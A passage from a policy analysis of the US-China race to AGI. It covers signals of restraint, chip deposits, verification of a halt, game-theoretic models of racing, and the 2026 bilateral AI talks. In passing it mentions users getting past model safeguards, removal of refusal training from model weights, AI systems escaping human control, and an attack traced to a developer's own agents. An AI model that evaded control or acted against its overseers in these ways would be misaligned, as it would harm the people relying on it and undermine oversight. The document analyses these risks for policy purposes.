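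A private assurance costs nothing to give, so it proves little. A government can make its word more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest sort these costly signals by when the government pays and whether its later behaviour changes the bill:

| Signal | What the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A penalty later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty, with disgrace as the penalty |
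| Sunk cost | A cost now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Installment cost | A cost later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | A cost now, which it recovers if it keeps its word | Chips or money that a third country holds as a deposit |

The troops and the base are textbook ways for a state to show that it is willing to fight, but spending of this kind is a poor way to show that a state is harmless. Suppose that dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 10 in a preventive war. A restrained A would spend up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive A would spend up to 110, because avoiding the war also lets it gain dominance. An aggressive A would therefore match whatever a restrained A spends to prove its good intentions, so B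 learns nothing. For this reason, Patell and Guest expect sunk and installment costs to fail to reassure a rival.

A penalty for breaking the promise is better, because a state that keeps its word never incurs it. In this example the penalty has to be at least 100. If it is 20, an aggressive A makes the promise, waits until it has AGI, then breaks the promise and accepts the penalty. If it is above 100, both kinds of A make the promise and keep it, so B is safe without knowing which kind it faces.

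Few penalties are large enough to keep A from breaking its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate next time, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the power-shift problem. To work, a penalty must still outweigh the temptation to break the promise once AGI has made A far richer and stronger.

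The type-shift problem is that A's aims can change. Game theorists call a player's hidden character its type, and it stays fixed in standard models of signalling. But leaders lose office or grow more ambitious, so a president's promise in 2028 is weak evidence of what Washington will want in 2030. Regular diplomacy helps somewhat, because each meeting gives B fresh evidence about the people now in charge. A record of restraint also helps, but the American attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 have probably weakened Washington's.

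Some of the measures Patell and Guest propose need no new technology. Congress could insist that the president consult it before using force against a foreign state. It could also tighten the rules on covert operations, which let a president inform only eight senior members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances. The Pentagon could stop giving weapons developed with AI its most secretive status, which limits what Congress learns about them. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave.

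None of these would stop a determined president, and their wording would matter a lot. A 2014 bill on war powers defined significant armed conflict as combat "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. A sudden strike by AI-designed machines might meet neither condition. Announcing rules for such weapons could also alarm B by suggesting that the weapons were nearly ready.

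Deposits look more promising, since the penalty doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. With money, it is hard to decide when to return the deposit, because a state could wait for the refund and then attack. Chips avoid this problem because their owner can use them remotely for as long as the arrangement lasts. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

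But the deposit would have to be enormous. At the price per gigawatt given earlier, even a 5-gigawatt complex would put at least $250 billion at risk, which is less than 1 percent of annual American output. That share would shrink if AGI made the economy boom. A might also retake the chips by force, though it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. The host could abuse its position by threatening the chips to win concessions unrelated to restraint.

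### Taking the option away

A could make itself unable to dominate, rather than just worse off if it did. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, A might build only AI systems that refuse anyone's request to design weapons for disarming a rival. If B were sure the guarantee would hold, it would no longer have to care what A's leaders wanted, which would remove both the power-shift and the type-shift problems.

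Nobody can yet give such a guarantee. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. B would therefore need to know that A had not altered the model since the last inspection and was not hiding another powerful one. Even a model that refused to design weapons could discover a material or sensor that A's engineers then used in a weapon.

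A model might also help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each generation may only help build successors that carry the same rule. They warn that a goal that survives every redesign would be very hard to correct if developers got it wrong. It would also be a dangerous tool for anyone who wanted to make worse principles permanent.

Weapons might be easier to restrict than AI models. In 1987 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon has to judge whether an attack has begun. Its owner would have reason to fool it into firing first, and the enemy would have reason to fool it into staying locked. Most of A's arsenal would also have to work this way, or B would worry about the rest.

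A simpler rule would restrict where a weapon can operate. Patell and Guest give the example of a long-range missile that disables itself if it crosses into a rival's airspace. This rule depends only on the missile's location, which is much easier to check. However, a nuclear missile that could not enter China would not deter it, so Washington would never accept the rule for its main deterrent. The rule would make more sense for underwater drones. If American drones could not operate in the waters where Chinese missile submarines patrol, China would have less reason to fear for its second-strike capability, and the United States would keep its own.

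A state could also arrange for its own assets to shut down if it struck first. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives the example of a switch that cuts the power to military data centres. The nearest precedent is the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments used it in 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A physical switch would not depend on other states' consent, but a rival could set it off with false evidence and cripple a country that had not attacked. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything so drastic today, and they aren't sure that it should.

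### Why a rival's doubts help

These difficulties are worst when B is certain that AGI will give A the means to dominate. Suppose an attack would definitely stop A's project and would harm B a tenth as much as subordination would. B then attacks if *d* × *u* is above 10 percent. Since B's certainty makes *d* 100 percent, A has to bring B's estimate of *u* below 10 percent, which no promise is likely to do.

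Now suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI could give any state such an advantage, and a 50 percent chance that A is on course to get it. Then *d* is 25 percent, and A only has to bring *u* below 40 percent. If attacking would be a third as bad for B as subordination, B has no reason to attack, whatever it thinks of A's intentions. A package of weak measures might therefore be enough, as Patell and Guest suggest, even though none of them would reassure a rival that was sure of the danger.

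If B expects A's advantage to be temporary, A's promise has to hold only until B catches up or finds another source of security. A deposit that A could recover five years after reaching AGI might cover that period.

A rival is easier to reassure while it doubts that advanced AI would bring dominance, but that doubt may not last. Each more capable model makes dominance easier to imagine, so a measure that would satisfy the rival this year may not satisfy it in three years. Washington would benefit most from restraint if it began early, when restraint seems least urgent.

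### Being able to live with a rival's lead

The AGI Rideout strategy is meant to help a state cope if its rival moves ahead. It borrows an idea from nuclear strategy, where a state that can ride out an attack can absorb it and retaliate afterwards, so it does not have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller, who propose the strategy, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against new weapons that AI might give an adversary. Their priority is to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, not to win the race or slow it.

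If the plan worked, a Chinese lead would be less frightening, so Washington would have less reason to cut corners on safety or to consider bombing Chinese data centres. Chinese sabotage would also achieve less. Another advantage is that the United States could adopt the plan alone, without trusting anyone.

But a United States that could survive anything China did would be no less dangerous to China, and some defences would make it more dangerous. In 1972 the superpowers agreed by treaty to limit missile defences, largely because a good shield would threaten the other side's deterrent and push it to build more missiles. Resilience reassures both countries only if both have it. China's new silos and mobile launchers help it survive an attack, so an American government that took the strategy seriously would have to see some benefit in a build-up it usually treats as a threat.

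*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. They would back this up by being open about their military posture and cooperating against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Each would invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and would improve its intelligence on the other's progress. Mazarr considers resilience most important, including dispersed and well-defended data centres and power and water systems that can keep running during an attack. He calls the result a resilient equilibrium.

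Mazarr objects that MAIM, unlike the nuclear balance, requires each side to be ready to strike first. He also thinks the greater danger comes from a series of smaller shocks, such as an engineered pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure or a system that escapes control. None of these would let one country dominate the others, and sabotaging a rival's laboratory would prevent few of them. The attack on Hugging Face is an example of the smaller shocks he describes.

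Parts of Mazarr's plan conflict. He wants both sides to know more about each other's projects, but he also lists hiding parts of an AI programme as a way to protect it. A pledge not to attack is hard to check when the most likely breach is covert sabotage. Keeping the two sides level is also difficult, since each country will want a lead in case its estimate of the other is wrong.

The plan also relies on superintelligence arriving gradually, but in that case the promises are hardly needed, because neither side is close to desperate. B would need them most if its rival suddenly pulled ahead, which is also when it would have the least reason to trust them. Mazarr allows for such moments and expects the resilience measures to absorb the shock. That is plausible for attacks on infrastructure but less so for a threat to B's nuclear forces, which B could not protect in a few months.

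### Stopping together

MIRI would remove the danger by halting the race. It has proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. Governments would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to enforce. If it worked, neither state would get AGI first, so neither would have that reason to attack the other.

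A halt is in one respect easier to verify than a promise of restraint, because B does not have to know what A's models would refuse to do, which nobody can measure reliably. B still needs to know that A's declared chips are not training anything too large, that A has no substantial stock of undeclared chips, and that A's researchers are not working on forbidden methods.

Inspectors could check declared chips, perhaps with the help of devices built into them. Satellites alone would miss many undeclared chips, so inspectors would have to trace chips from the factory. Tracing is practical for new chips because few factories make the most advanced ones, but both countries already have large stocks, and China makes its own chips. Research would be hardest to check, because a small team can work out a better training method without a large building or unusual electricity use.

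The usual objection to an agreement is that one side would cheat and gain a decisive lead while the other kept its word. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then built a vast secret programme. The temptation to cheat would be much greater with superintelligence.

How much a cheater could gain depends on how long it would have to hide. Suppose the forbidden model needs a million advanced chips for a year, and a cheater has hidden 50,000. With the same methods, it would need twenty years. If inspectors have a 30 percent chance of catching it in any year, its chance of finishing undetected is less than one in a thousand. But if its researchers find a method that needs a tenth of the computing, it will finish in two years, with a 49 percent chance of escaping detection. Limits on chips therefore lose much of their value if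 research continues in secret, and research is the part of the agreement that inspectors can check least well.

Even if one side cheats, an agreement is still better than an open race in some respects. A rival that is racing can use all its chips and recruit openly, while a cheater must make do with what it can hide. If inspectors caught the cheater halfway, the other side could restart its own work, and with a million chips to the cheater's 50,000 it might well finish first. It could do this only if the agreement had not destroyed its chips, but leaving chips idle would let either side withdraw and resume the race within weeks. Keeping them in use for permitted work, under inspection, seems the best compromise, though it makes the inspectors' job harder.

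Cheating is harder to punish when the cheater is a nuclear power. Washington and Beijing together could put heavy pressure on a third country that broke the rules. If one of them cheated, the other could resume its own work, impose sanctions, or resort to the sabotage that MAIM relies on. The country responding would at least be enforcing a limit that both had accepted, with evidence from inspectors instead of spies.

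For now, politics is a larger obstacle than technology. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects no "grand bargain" or AI arms control treaty for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Some American politicians disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic House member who has called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence.

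### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi ordered talks on AI in May 2026, and the talks began in the United States in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired the first session. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

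Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Without the first step, the channel would often go unused. Even with it, Washington could have told Beijing nothing useful about the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested filling some of these gaps by having the two sides define what counts as a major risk, set deadlines for reporting a model that escapes control, and decide what happens if one side fails to report.

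After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails". Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, and Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The agreement is cheap talk in Patell and Guest's sense, though it might still influence how officers on both sides design their systems.

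The US and Chinese governments set the second round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, an opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Almost everything on the agenda for these talks concerns accidents, criminals and AI that escapes control. The talks could prevent a war that begins with a misunderstanding, and they give the two governments a place to negotiate stronger commitments. They do little about the fear that one country will use AGI to dominate the other, and neither side has offered to make a deposit, restrict a weapon or allow an inspection. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That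 would rule out holding American chips in another country as a guarantee.

American chip policy may work against reassurance more directly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which he thinks makes cooperation harder. But a state that expects to catch up also has less reason to attack. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. If China's leaders ever concluded that such controls made catching up impossible, they would lose one of their strongest reasons to wait.

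## Weighing the risk of war against the risk of a rival getting AGI first

Most policies for staying ahead in AI, such as chip controls, make a rival less likely to get AGI first but may also make it more likely to attack. Deciding whether to adopt one therefore means comparing a war between great powers with a world in which only the rival has AGI.

The two catastrophes are hard to compare because they differ in kind. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but the survivors could start to rebuild. Domination by a state with superintelligence might kill few people but be permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds a third risk, losing control of the AI, which could be worse than either and which a race makes more likely no matter who leads.

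### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in 2024, writing that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). In a 2024 essay quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. Trump has declared "that America is going to win it", a statement that the essay *Please don't win the AI race* quotes and opposes.

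The latest statements are much the same. In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing "geopolitical rivals".

There is a serious argument for fearing that a rival will get AGI first. A country that falls behind in a technology can usually catch up later, but if AGI gave its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, the loser might never get another chance. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use the advantage to end free elections and impose its methods of control on other countries. Past dictatorships depended on soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes changed sides, but a government that could give their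 work to obedient AI systems would no longer face that risk.

A leader also has choices that a follower lacks. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its system safer or offer China a share of the benefits, but if it were behind, it could only hope that China did the same. If China is going to race anyway, American restraint removes only part of the danger, because a Chinese system could also escape control.

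*Against racing to AGI* gives a fair account of two further arguments before disputing them. The first is that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so each year of delay would postpone those benefits. The second is that research on making AI safe may depend on having very capable systems, both to study and to use as researchers, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety research too.

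The case for racing also depends on nuclear deterrence. If deterrence makes a Chinese attack on American data centres as unlikely as Burdette and Demelash think, racing adds little to the risk of war and protects the United States from losing permanently to a rival that gets AGI first.

### How the racers' beliefs count against them

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to get it a decisive military advantage over every other state, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that under those assumptions a state can race without a serious risk of war in only three situations.

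If the rival hasn't noticed what superintelligence would mean, it isn't racing to build it, and the leader has lost its main reason to hurry. But Washington might expect Beijing to notice in a few years and want to finish before then. The leader might also hide its progress, though Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely for such a large project. A rival can find the buildings, but it may misjudge what is happening inside them.

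The remaining possibility is that the rival has no reason to attack because it expects to win. It would expect that only if the race were close, and a close race leaves the leader no time to stop and make the system safe. This is a problem for the racers' best argument, because a lead big enough to give the leader time for safety also gives the rival a reason to attack.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can copy American research, racing gives the United States little lead, but if security keeps them out, China has more reason to use force. Strict security would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single strike could do more damage.

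If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, the other risks of the race would also be higher. For that to happen, AI would have to improve faster than rivals could respond, which would leave researchers very little time to work out how to control it. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a race that doubles the speed of AI development. Safety researchers would then have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaced it.

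Winning the race could harm a state even if it kept control of its superintelligence. Whoever ran the system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over the rest of the world. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much more likely, so American democracy might not survive an American victory. They describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as successive barriers to winning the race. A state with an 80 percent chance of getting past each would have a 51 percent chance of getting past all three.

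The argument works best against people who are sure that superintelligence would be decisive. Someone who thinks it has a 30 percent chance of being decisive can race as insurance, and can expect Beijing to be similarly unsure. Katzke and Futerman also concede that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as letting the leader build superintelligence. An attack is therefore rational only if the rival believes it can keep the war limited. They cite a war game in which lagging states regularly turned to military conflict, but its players, like those in the exercises described earlier, faced no real consequences.

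### If the leader slows down

If the United States slowed down and China pulled ahead, the United States would be the one afraid of its rival's lead. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres to keep Beijing from an AI monopoly, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might make the same threat against an American project. Slowing down may therefore only postpone the danger of war until China takes the lead.

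Let *a* be the chance that China attacks if the United States is about to get AGI first, and *b* the chance that the United States attacks if China is. Suppose that racing raises America's chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers China's from 0.5 to 0.2. The chance of war then changes by 0.3 × (*a* − *b*). If both states are equally likely to attack, racing does not change the risk of war. If *a* is 5 percent and *b* is 10 percent, racing lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points. It is plausible that *b* is higher than *a*, since an American strike would be easier to carry out than a Chinese one.

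A state that alone has AGI might also attack its rivals before they get it, as a commentary published by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out. Racing changes which government would be tempted to do so.

This symmetry is the best reply to Katzke and Futerman, but it holds only if somebody will soon be first whatever the United States does. Racing could also produce a winner where there would have been none. Suppose that if the United States holds back, China has a 50 percent chance of being first, the United States has a 20 percent chance, and there is a 30 percent chance that neither gains a decisive lead. If the United States races, China's chance falls to 20 percent, the United States' chance rises to 80 percent, and one of them is certain to gain a decisive lead. If whoever is about to win has a 10 percent chance of being attacked, racing raises the chance of war from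 7 to 10 percent. If the chance of being attacked is 30 percent, racing raises the chance of war from 21 to 30 percent.

Slowing down would also give both states time to protect their nuclear forces and agree on ways to check each other's projects. That time is worth much less if the rival uses it to race. *Against racing to AGI* deliberately takes no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless. It argues that no government can be certain of this, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so a state that races because it fears its opponent will do so can make that happen.

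Its evidence from July 2025 was that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models openly. Some of that evidence is out of date, since Beijing and Chinese laboratories now take AGI more seriously. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, still finds that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. American policy can therefore still influence how hard China pursues AGI, though probably less than it could in 2025.

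### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that racing cuts the chance that the rival gets AGI first from 0.5 to 0.2, and that the rival getting it first is half as bad as a great-power war. The benefit of racing is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, equivalent to avoiding a 0.15 chance of war. Racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.15 to the chance of war. If it also adds 0.05 to the chance of a loss of control that is as bad as war, the limit falls to 0.10.

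In general, the limit on added war risk is the reduction in the rival's chance of being first times how bad that outcome is relative to war, minus the added chance of losing control times how bad losing control is relative to war. The table changes one input at a time and includes the risk of losing control throughout.

| Input changed | Most that racing can add to the chance of war and still pay |
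|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A rival's AGI is as bad as war | 0.25 |
| A rival's AGI is a tenth as bad as war | −0.02 |
| Racing cuts the rival's chance only to 0.4 | 0 |
| The rival's chance without a race was only 0.25 | −0.025 |
| Losing control is three times as bad as war | 0 |

A negative limit means that racing is worthwhile only if it makes war less likely. The result depends heavily on whether racing holds the rival back. The leader gains little or nothing by racing if the rival would have had a 25 percent chance of being first without a race, or if the rival responds by racing almost as hard.

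The risk of war, by comparison, may not decide the matter alone. An earlier example put the chance of general war at about 8.5 percent if one state seemed close to a dangerous lead. If racing raises the chance of a state getting that close by 30 percentage points, as in the example with a possible draw, it raises the chance of war by about 2.6 points. That is well within the 10-point limit and only about half of the 5 points that racing was assumed to add to the chance of losing control. The case against racing is weaker if it rests only on the danger of attack than if it also counts the danger of losing control.

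Katzke and Futerman show how a state could knowingly accept a terrible risk. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that, if it holds back, China will develop superintelligence instead, leading to either Chinese dominance or loss of control. If the United States regards these outcomes as equally bad, it goes ahead. But the example leaves out war. If going ahead also raised the chance of an equally bad war by 10 percentage points, it would be no better than holding back.

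The choice also assumes that human extinction is no worse than foreign domination. Suppose that a Chinese project would carry the same 10 percent risk of losing control. Holding back then means a 2 percent chance of losing control and an 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance. Going ahead is better only if losing control is less than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance, and many people would consider it far worse than that. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, said that he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than risk ending humanity, though governments do not usually reason this way.

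### Why higher stakes do not settle the question

In the table, the limit rises to 0.25 if a rival's AGI is as bad as war. The more decisive AGI is, the more Washington has to fear from a Chinese lead, but Beijing also has more to fear from an American one, so the risk of war rises too. More decisive AGI therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for racing.

Let *d* be the chance that the first AGI brings dominance. Suppose that coming second is half as bad as war if it does and costs nothing otherwise, so racing gains 0.15 × *d*. Suppose also that racing adds *k* × *d* to the chance of war, where *k* is the increase if everyone is sure that AGI is decisive. Without the risk of losing control, racing pays whenever *k* is below 0.15, whatever the value of *d*. The importance of AGI drops out. If racing also adds 0.05 to the chance of losing control, it pays when

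(0.15 − *k*) × *d* > 0.05.

If *k* is 0.05, *d* has to be above 50 percent. If *k* is 0.10 or more, racing never pays.

The rival's response may instead jump at a threshold. Suppose that China does nothing until it puts *d* above 50 percent, and that racing then adds 0.20 to the chance of war. If both sides put *d* at 40 percent, the United States gains 0.06 from racing and loses 0.05 through the risk of accidents, for a net gain of 0.01. At 60 percent it gains 0.09 but loses 0.25, because the added risk of war now counts too, for a net loss of 0.16. American talk of a winner-takes-all race could raise Beijing's estimate of *d* above 50 percent.

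America's gain from racing depends on what AGI will do, but the risk of war depends on what Beijing thinks it will do. A race is most attractive to Washington if AGI would be decisive and Beijing doubts it, which is a reason to race quietly, if at all. It is least attractive if AGI would bring no lasting advantage but Beijing expects one, because the United States would then risk war for very little.

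### When holding back is an equilibrium

Supporters of racing often describe the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race although both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and the task is to give each state enough confidence that the other will hold back.

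*Against racing to AGI* starts with the payoffs as racers see them and changes them step by step. The table shows each version beside Katzke and Futerman's payoffs. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it should hold back too.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
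|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Never enough |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Never enough |
| With doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Certainty, and then only a tie |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Above 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Above 11% |

*Against racing to AGI* warns readers not to rely on its exact numbers, since only their order matters to its argument. That order shows that making a race between both states more dangerous, as the second row does, gives neither state a reason to hold back alone. The payoff that matters is the one a state gets if it races while the other doesn't. The risk of preventive war belongs in that column, because a state that races alone is the most likely to pull ahead and invite an attack. The paper lowers that payoff only for doubts about dominance, and lowering it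 for the danger of attack as well would have made its case stronger.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out a general condition. Two identical countries choose at the same moment between a careful approach and an accelerated one, and exactly one of them gets AGI. The first gets a payoff of *F* and the second gets *S*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *H*, which covers accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

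(0.5 − *x*) × (*F* − *S*) > *H*.

If *H* is larger than the left side, mutual care and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual care. With *F* at 10, *S* at 2 and *x* at 0.3, *H* has to be above 1.6.

In this model, a country always accelerates if it expects its rival to, because *H* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. This is a formal version of the racers' argument, and it depends on that assumption about *H*. If a second racer made an accident or a war more likely, it might make sense for a country to hold back even if its rival didn't. Abraham and colleagues list this as a change that could alter the result.

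They also assume that *H* doesn't depend on the size of the prize, an assumption the previous calculation dropped. If a bigger prize makes war more likely, so that *H* is a fixed fraction *h* of (*F* − *S*), the condition becomes 0.5 − *x* > *h*. The size of the prize drops out again, and the result depends on how much speed improves a country's chance of winning compared with how quickly the danger grows with the stakes.

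AI development takes years, so Abraham and colleagues also model it as a series of rounds, each of which might produce AGI. Countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let *r* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and *J* the extra amount a country earns in a round when both are careful, compared with what it would earn by accelerating alone. If each country picks one approach and keeps to it, mutual care is an equilibrium when

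((1 − *r*) / *r*) × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*F* − *S*) − *H*] < *J*.

If *J* is positive, a distant AGI makes care easier to sustain, because ordinary earnings count for more. But *J* may well be negative, since a company that releases better models sooner tends to earn more now, and a distant AGI would then make care harder to sustain.

Cooperation becomes easier if countries can respond to each other. Suppose each promises to be careful until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. Suppose also that the numbers above still hold, with *H* at 1, and that a country earns 1 per round if both are careful, 1.2 if it accelerates alone and 0.8 if both accelerate. Mutual care is then an equilibrium if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 60 percent, whereas without the threat of a response it never is. The threat works only if each country can see that the other has accelerated,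 so Abraham and colleagues put great weight on verification. Automated research would be the hardest kind of acceleration to see.

Neither country in their model can attack the other. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, starts with a game between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

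Repetition can help cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes matters worse in Root's. One possible reason is that a player who cheats normally has to fear retaliation in the next round, whereas a country that gets a wonder weapon may not. Each round then gives the rival another chance to end the contest. Repeated dealings between the United States and China are reassuring only if neither expects a sudden breakthrough.

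In the RAND models, as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, shared danger can make restraint rational. A government that fears losing control of AI therefore has a reason to hold back, but it may still race if it also fears the rival's victory. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries agree about the benefits and the risks. If Washington thinks the danger is small and Beijing thinks it is large, Beijing may have to race even though it would prefer that both countries be careful.

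### If AGI is distant or not decisive

*Against racing to AGI* points out that unless the winner gains dominance, the losers can eventually catch up and there is no finishing line. Katzke and Futerman add that if AI changes the economy gradually, a country may gain more by using it widely than by inventing it first. If China concentrated on wide use and the United States on leading models, each might think it was ahead.

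If AGI would not let one state dominate others, a rival's AGI is less of a threat, but war is just as bad. Suppose that a rival's AGI and losing control of AGI would each be a tenth as bad as war, since a system that cannot dominate states is also less dangerous when it escapes. With the other numbers unchanged, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.025 to the probability of war. People who doubt that AGI would bring dominance should therefore be less willing than others to risk war over it. They still cannot ignore the danger of a preventive attack, because a rival might believe that AGI would bring dominance even if they don't.

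The comparison also depends on when AGI arrives. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the estimates implied a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. If it is twenty years away, a lead gained now will probably disappear first, because rivals can copy or steal much of the work. Governments would also have time to set up inspections and build trust. If it is two years away, a current lead and an attack both matter far more, and governments have almost no time to negotiate.

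Sarah Kreps's argument for shortening the ambiguous period before AGI also depends on whether racing raises the yearly risk of war. If that risk were 2 percent at either pace, cutting the period from ten years to five would lower the total chance of war by about 9 percentage points. If racing raised the yearly risk to 4 percent, five years of racing would be about as dangerous as ten years of going slowly.

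### Measures that suit either view

The ability to stop an AI project is the clearest example of a measure that makes sense whether or not AGI proves near and decisive. *Against racing to AGI* observes that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if nobody can halt a project that fails them. Supporters of racing need that ability too, because a country gains nothing by building AGI first if it then loses control of it.

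Better ways to check on a rival's project also help both camps. They make an agreement possible, and they let a government that wants to race see whether it has to hurry. Resilience, the aim of the strategy Frelinger and Mueller propose, comes close to helping both camps too, though a defence that protects only one country can alarm its rival.

States racing to build advanced AI can keep people in charge of nuclear launches without giving up anything they should value. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, and that a weaker state losing ground might find automatic retaliation attractive. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. An AI in control of launches could misread a crisis, or be deceived by an enemy, and start a nuclear war that neither government wanted.

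In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to bring supporters and opponents of racing together around two conditions for benefiting from AI. People must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and relations between competing states must be stable enough to make this possible. Few on either side would reject these conditions, but the two sides disagree about how fast to go, which the conditions don't determine.

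A conspicuous national crash programme is not worth the risk unless it would greatly reduce China's chance of being first and China would probably not respond with force. If AGI is distant or not decisive, the programme wastes money and may frighten China for no benefit. If AGI is near and decisive, the programme gives China its strongest reason to attack. The United States could instead pursue a broad lead in technology, including AI that companies and public services can use. Katzke and Futerman likewise think a general advantage over China does not require a race to superintelligence.
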